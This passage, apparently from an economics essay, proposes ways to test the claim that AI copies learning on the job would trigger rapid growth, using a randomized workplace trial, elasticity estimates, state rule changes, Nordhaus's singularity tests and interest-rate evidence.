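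Suppose the call centre itself switches to copies. It used to pay its staff 100 and now pays 60 to an American AI company for the same work. The centre's owner gains 40, the staff lose 100, and 60 leaves the country. The Philippines as a whole gains only if the former staff find other work worth more than 60. If rivals make the same switch and the price of the service falls by 20, that work would have to be worth more than 80. The staff might find such work quickly in a country with plenty of other jobs, but they might not in one that relied on call centres because it had few other good jobs.

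Much of the 60 is probably profit, since 01.me estimates that an agent sells for several times what it costs to run. Unless competition lowers prices, that profit goes to shareholders, mostly in rich countries, and the American government can tax it, whereas the Philippine government used to tax the wages.

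## Measurements that would confirm or refute the claim

Sutskever gave neither a growth rate nor a date, so no statistic published so far could prove him wrong. A testable version of his claim needs both. One could call growth rapid if a country's output rises by more than 5 percent a year, about twice the recent American rate, for three years, and keep 30 percent as the threshold for explosive growth. It also helps to state in advance which results would count against the claim. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) does this for a gloomier forecast, in which rapid adoption of AI destroys demand. It gives an indicator, a data source and a refuting result for each of its eleven predictions. The table below does something similar for the six conditions.

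| Condition | Measurement | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI learns jobs as people do | Cost of accepted work over six months in one job, with the model unchanged | Copies' costs fall as far as new employees' costs | Copies stop improving after a few weeks while employees continue |
| 2. Copies are many and cheap | World capacity in digital workers; full price of an hour's accepted work | Capacity triples yearly and the price stays below wages | Demand for chips, or the cost of checking, pushes the price above wages |
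| 3. Learning is pooled | First-week results of a new copy that has the others' lessons | It starts where experienced copies left off, even at a new employer | Lessons help only where copies learned them, or firms refuse to share |
| 4. Firms and laws allow wide deployment | Share of each occupation's work that AI does without a person approving every case | The share rises in medicine, law and building as well as software | AI mostly writes drafts for people to check, though trials show it could do more |
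| 5. Output rises fast | Growth of output, leaving out data-centre construction; productivity in care and building | Growth above 5 percent for three years, with gains in the slow sectors | Growth stays near 2 percent after the first four conditions hold |
| 6. Gains are uneven | Labour share, pay by occupation, and growth in places with different rules | Pay and growth diverge as deployment spreads | Wages keep pace with output and places grow together |

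Researchers would have to test the conditions roughly in order. Growth near 2 percent today, for example, does not refute condition 5, because no AI meets condition 1 yet. The strongest evidence against the claim would be an economy that still grew at 2 percent after many copies that learn like people had been deployed. Growth of 10 percent from models that never learned on the job would confirm the boom but not Sutskever's explanation of it.

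### A trial with copies and new employees

The trial needs a job that people do at a computer, that many employers need to fill, and whose results can be judged within days, such as handling insurance claims. Suppose 200 employers each have one vacancy and agree to fill it by random assignment. Fifty get a new employee, and 50 get a copy that does not share what it learns. The other 100 get copies grouped into ten pools of ten, where each copy shares what it learns only within its pool.

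If costs typically vary by about 40 percent between positions, 50 positions in each of two groups give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. Pooled copies share both lessons and mistakes, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent workers. If a tenth of the variation in costs is common to a whole pool of ten, the trial needs 1.9 times as many pooled copies, which is why the pooled group has 100. A single pool of 100 copies would be much less informative because it would provide only one observation of the effects of pooling.

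The outcome to track each month is

$\text{cost per accepted item} = \dfrac{\text{pay or computing} + \text{training and checking} + \text{repairs}}{\text{items accepted}}.$

Reviewers should judge the work without knowing who did it, and check it again three months later for mistakes that took time to appear. If an employee resigns, the total should include the cost of finding and training a replacement.

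Both the level of this cost and its change over time matter. Suppose a new employee is paid 200 dollars a day, takes up 100 dollars of a colleague's time, and completes ten acceptable claims, so each claim costs 30 dollars. By the sixth month, the employee takes up only 20 dollars of the colleague's time and completes 20 claims, at 11 dollars each. A copy that uses 40 dollars of computing and 200 dollars of checking to complete 20 claims a day costs 12 dollars a claim from the start. If the copy never improves, it is cheaper than the employee for most of the trial but more expensive by the end. A one-month trial would have favoured the copy without revealing that it doesn't learn.

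The developer must keep the model and its harness fixed for the six months. Each week, the researchers should also give a sample of the same claims to a fresh copy with no memory. The better existing experiments do this, but over much shorter periods. In the fourth month, every employer could change a procedure to show whether the copies had learned the reasons for it or only the habit of following it.

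At the end of the trial, the researchers would send new copies, given a pool's lessons, to offices outside it. If the copies performed like six-month veterans on their first day, pooling would have done what no training scheme for people can do. If they performed like beginners, the pool probably contained little more than facts about particular offices. Either result would apply to claims handling and similar work, but would be weak evidence about surgery, where the consequences of a decision take longer to appear.

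### Estimating σ from falling prices

When AI work gets cheaper, the change in what firms spend on it depends on how well it substitutes for other work. With a fixed set of tasks,

$\dfrac{S_{\text{AI}}}{S_{\text{other}}} = k\left(\dfrac{P_{\text{AI}}}{P_{\text{other}}}\right)^{1-\sigma},$

where $S$ is spending, $P$ is price and $k$ is a constant. Suppose the relative price of AI work halves. If σ is 0.5, relative spending is multiplied by $0.5^{0.5}$, or 0.71, because firms buy more AI work but not enough to make up for the lower price. If σ is 2, it is multiplied by $0.5^{-1}$, or 2. If σ is 1, it doesn't change.

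To estimate σ, a developer could choose half of several hundred firms at random and offer them a 50 percent discount for a year. Ordinary price cuts are less useful because they often coincide with the release of better models, and firms that negotiate discounts tend to be those planning to use more AI. The price should be measured per piece of accepted work, since a model priced at half as much per token but using four times as many tokens doubles the price of the job. A year may be too short for firms to reorganise, in which case the experiment would underestimate the long-run σ.

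Newly automated tasks can make σ look higher than it is. Suppose σ is 0.5, and a firm spends 10 on tasks that AI does and 90 on all others. The price of AI then halves. If spending on the other tasks stays the same, spending on the original AI tasks falls to 7.1. But AI now costs no more than people do for some of the other tasks, on which the firm spends 10, so the firm automates those too. It now spends 17.1 on AI and 80 on the rest, and the ratio of AI spending to other spending has nearly doubled. A researcher who looked only at the totals would report a σ of 1.9 and conclude that weak links did not matter.

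Researchers can fix this by listing each firm's tasks before the discount starts, estimating σ from the tasks AI was already doing, and counting newly automated tasks separately. σ measures how tightly the remaining tasks limit output, and the count measures how fast the list of remaining tasks shrinks. An AI that learned on the job would mainly change the count.

Estimates can depend on what the researcher counts as an input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI developers between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for the computing used in experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing directly, this elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with the leading models, it was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically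 indistinguishable from zero. The first value would allow AI to keep speeding up its own development without more chips, and the second would probably prevent it. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year.

### Places that change their rules at different times

Suppose some American states let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval in 2027, others do so in 2029, and the rest never do. If the output of clinics grows by 12 percent over two years in the first group and by 7 percent in states that have not yet changed their rules, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. States that changed earlier are a poor comparison for those that change later, because their clinics' output may still be growing as a result of their own reform, which would make the later reforms appear to have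 no effect.

The hardest problem is that legislators change rules in response to the economy. A state with a booming health-technology industry has more companies lobbying for looser rules, and it would have grown quickly anyway. A state in a slump may loosen its rules to attract business and then recover for other reasons. Researchers should check whether the groups were growing at the same rate for several years before the rule changed. Better still, they could study changes whose timing current legislators did not choose, such as a court ruling or the expiry of a law on a date set long before. They could also compare clinics with businesses in the same state that the rule does not affect.

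Comparing neighbouring states can exaggerate a reform's effect if businesses relocate. If a reform moves clinics with an output of 100 from one state to its neighbour, the comparison shows a difference of 200 although the country has gained nothing. The comparison should also run for many years, because only a lead that keeps growing would suggest a lasting effect on the growth rate.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* proposes a similar comparison between occupations, using the timing of generative AI's deployment. As early evidence, it reports that wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can hardly be the cause. Good records allow much more precise estimates. A study of Danish payrolls, cited by State Street, found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release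 and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looks for signs of a boom in national statistics. He models an economy in which computers and software improve quickly and can substitute for labour. In his example, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between this capital and labour is 1.25, and the capital improves by 10 percent a year. The capital's share of income rises, so its improvement contributes more and more of total growth, and after about 70 years growth accelerates uncontrollably. He counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity.

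The model implies six tests, which Nordhaus applied to American data from before ChatGPT. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same indicators, with rules for rating the strength of each sign. The last column of the table combines newer figures from several sources.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Unclear; close to 1 | Most studies find 0.3 to 0.7 |
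| Productivity growth is rising | No | Up from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year since 2019, cause disputed |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Income not paid to workers has reached 47 percent, a record |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Capital growth slowed through 2025 |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | AI spending has risen from 3 to a forecast 14 percent of private investment |
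| Industries that use computers show unrecorded gains | No | No clear gain outside technology firms |

Productivity is the most disputed measurement. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who concludes that AI is contributing a lot because output in information and communication industries rose while employment there fell. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that the same thing happens when firms shed surplus staff after a downturn. Across the economy, labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output growth has barely changed. Capital growth has also slowed, which would be surprising if firms were replacing many workers with machines.

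Capital's share of income has been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20 percent when that share passes 80 percent. If capital's share keeps rising at its current pace, it will go from 47 percent to 80 percent by about the 2090s, close to his estimate of 2100. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share falls by more than 4 points a year until 2030. A few years of change that fast would be hard to explain by the old trend, though rising monopoly profits can also lower labour's share.

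These tests would detect a gradual transition better than a sudden one. Nordhaus could reasonably extend past trends in computing because computers have improved steadily for decades, but an AI that learned any job could break those trends within a few years. Explosive growth also doesn't require a positive result on the first test, since growth in the task models can explode with σ well below 1 if machines can do everything. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also warns that its indicators are consistent with a coming explosion but don't prove that one is coming.

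### Interest rates and the expectations of investors

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to infer whether investors expect an AI boom. In the simplest version,

$r = \rho + \theta g,$

where $r$ is the interest rate after inflation, $g$ is expected growth, $\rho$ is impatience and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31. A high risk of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die have no reason to save. Higher rates therefore could not distinguish a coming boom from a coming catastrophe.

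Chow and colleagues support the link with data on inflation-protected bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89. Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the American 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent in March, the highest in over 20 years but within its historical range. He takes this as evidence against 30 percent growth in the near future, but says that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect from real rates. Nominal risk-free rates were higher during the 1990s productivity boom than they are now, according to The Overshoot.

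How much a low interest rate rules out depends on how likely investors think fast growth is. Suppose growth will either stay at 2 percent for 30 years or jump to 30 percent for the last ten. With the same ρ and θ, the 30-year rate would be as follows.

| Chance of the late boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.3 percent |
| 50 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Certain | 12.3 percent |

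As investors assign a higher probability to explosive growth, the interest rate rises slowly at first, because a safe bond is worth most to its owner if the boom never comes. Investors could give explosive growth a one-in-ten chance and hardly move the rate. They could also be wrong. In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues acknowledged that low rates might mean markets were badly underestimating AI.

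Uncertainty weakens the signal further, since people who fear for their future save more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses investment instead. Five American technology firms spent 155 billion dollars on equipment and buildings in 2022 and plan to spend about 755 billion in 2026. To justify such spending, the AI sector's productivity would have to rise about 2.7 times. In the paper's model, expected long-run growth reaches about 7 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because the outcome is so risky. The calculation assumes the firms have judged their investments correctly, so it is better evidence of what executives believe than of what will happen.

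Long-term bond yields have fallen after releases of new AI models, the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds around the dates of 30 releases by leading developers. The drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under a simple model, the falls in yields imply that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If those effects added up, 30 releases would have removed about 1.5 points, most of normal growth, which suggests that the simple model is missing something.

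AI might lower interest rates by shifting income to wealthy people, who save more of it. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also doubts that investors are lowering their growth forecasts. One explanation its contributors have proposed for lower yields is that AI growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rise around releases of models that anyone may download and modify, so yields may depend on who stands to profit as well as on how capable the model is. By contrast, Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, calculates that competition for a share of AI's future income could raise rates substantially before any breakthrough.

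Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested whether AI explains the rise of about one percentage point in the long-run real rate since 2020. Over the three days around each AI release, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. The rise must have come on other days, and news about government debt explained only about a fifth of it.

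Prices may also become harder to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, and its *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) argues that AI will make some things much cheaper and others not. Households could then face very different inflation rates, and so different real interest rates. On balance, a jump of several percentage points in long-term real rates would be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary. Today's rates are good evidence that few investors are confident of explosive growth soon, but we can infer little from them about a boom of 5 percent.

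### Which signals come first

The workplace trial could give results within a year, and prices, chip capacity and investment change before most firms have reorganised around AI. Interest rates and share prices can move earlier still, but they reflect expectations. The next sign would be AI doing a larger share of work without people checking it, followed by productivity gains in construction and care. Labour's share and the pay of exposed occupations should change at about the same time. National growth changes last, once copies are numerous compared with people.

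A modest boom would also take a long time to confirm. If growth normally varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, it would take about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure that the average has risen by 1 point. A rise of 3 points would show up in about two years, and a rise of 10 points in one. Differences between countries would take longer to confirm, because a country that gets AI later can look like one that will never catch up.

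GDP can also miss what people gain. Suppose a family replaces a tutor who costs 2,000 dollars a year with an AI tutor that costs 240. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a lower price and no loss of output. If they treat the AI tutor as a new product, they record a 1,760 dollar drop in tutoring output, even if the child learns more. A free tutor would not appear in GDP. A price index also cannot measure what people gain when a product first becomes available, because the product had no earlier price.

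This problem is smaller for AI that firms use. As Nordhaus points out, if statisticians underestimate how good computers have become, the industries that use them should appear to grow more productive for no visible reason. A huge boom in business output would therefore be hard to miss, but statisticians could miss a large improvement in free advice or entertainment. Physical counts, such as the number of homes completed or operations performed, would help catch errors in both directions. Researchers can also ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a month.

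### What a complete model would need

None of the existing simulations connects a copy's daily work to what AI can do next. The simplest way to add this would be to track a stock of useful experience, $E$, in years of work:

$\dot{E} = \eta N - \delta E.$

$N$ is the number of copies at work, $\eta$ is the fraction of their experience that is both new and shared, and $\delta$ is the rate at which experience goes out of date. If $N$ is one million, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.2 per year, $E$ settles at 500,000 years. Doubling the number of copies would less than double $E$, because $\eta$ would fall as their cases overlapped.

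The model would then need to specify how experience extends the list of tasks AI can do, and how profits from those tasks pay for more chips and copies. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) contains part of this loop. In its model, data accumulate as the economy operates. More data alone or more capital alone can produce only limited growth, but increasing both can make output infinite in finite time, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. A model of Sutskever and Patel's claim would have to add the obstacles: human checking, licensing laws, tasks that need robots, and the time it takes to build power stations. It would also need investors who can be wrong, unlike the planner in *GATE*.

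To cover friendlier rules, the model would need at least two countries that trade, copy each other's technology and pay different wages. Sytsma's model of rival blocs leaves out trade and, in its main version, weak links. The three studies could supply some of the missing values. The trial would measure learning and pooling, the discount study would measure σ, and the study of changes in state law would measure how much rules affect deployment. The value of σ for the last few human tasks would still be a guess, because nobody can observe how well firms manage without those tasks until AI does nearly everything else.
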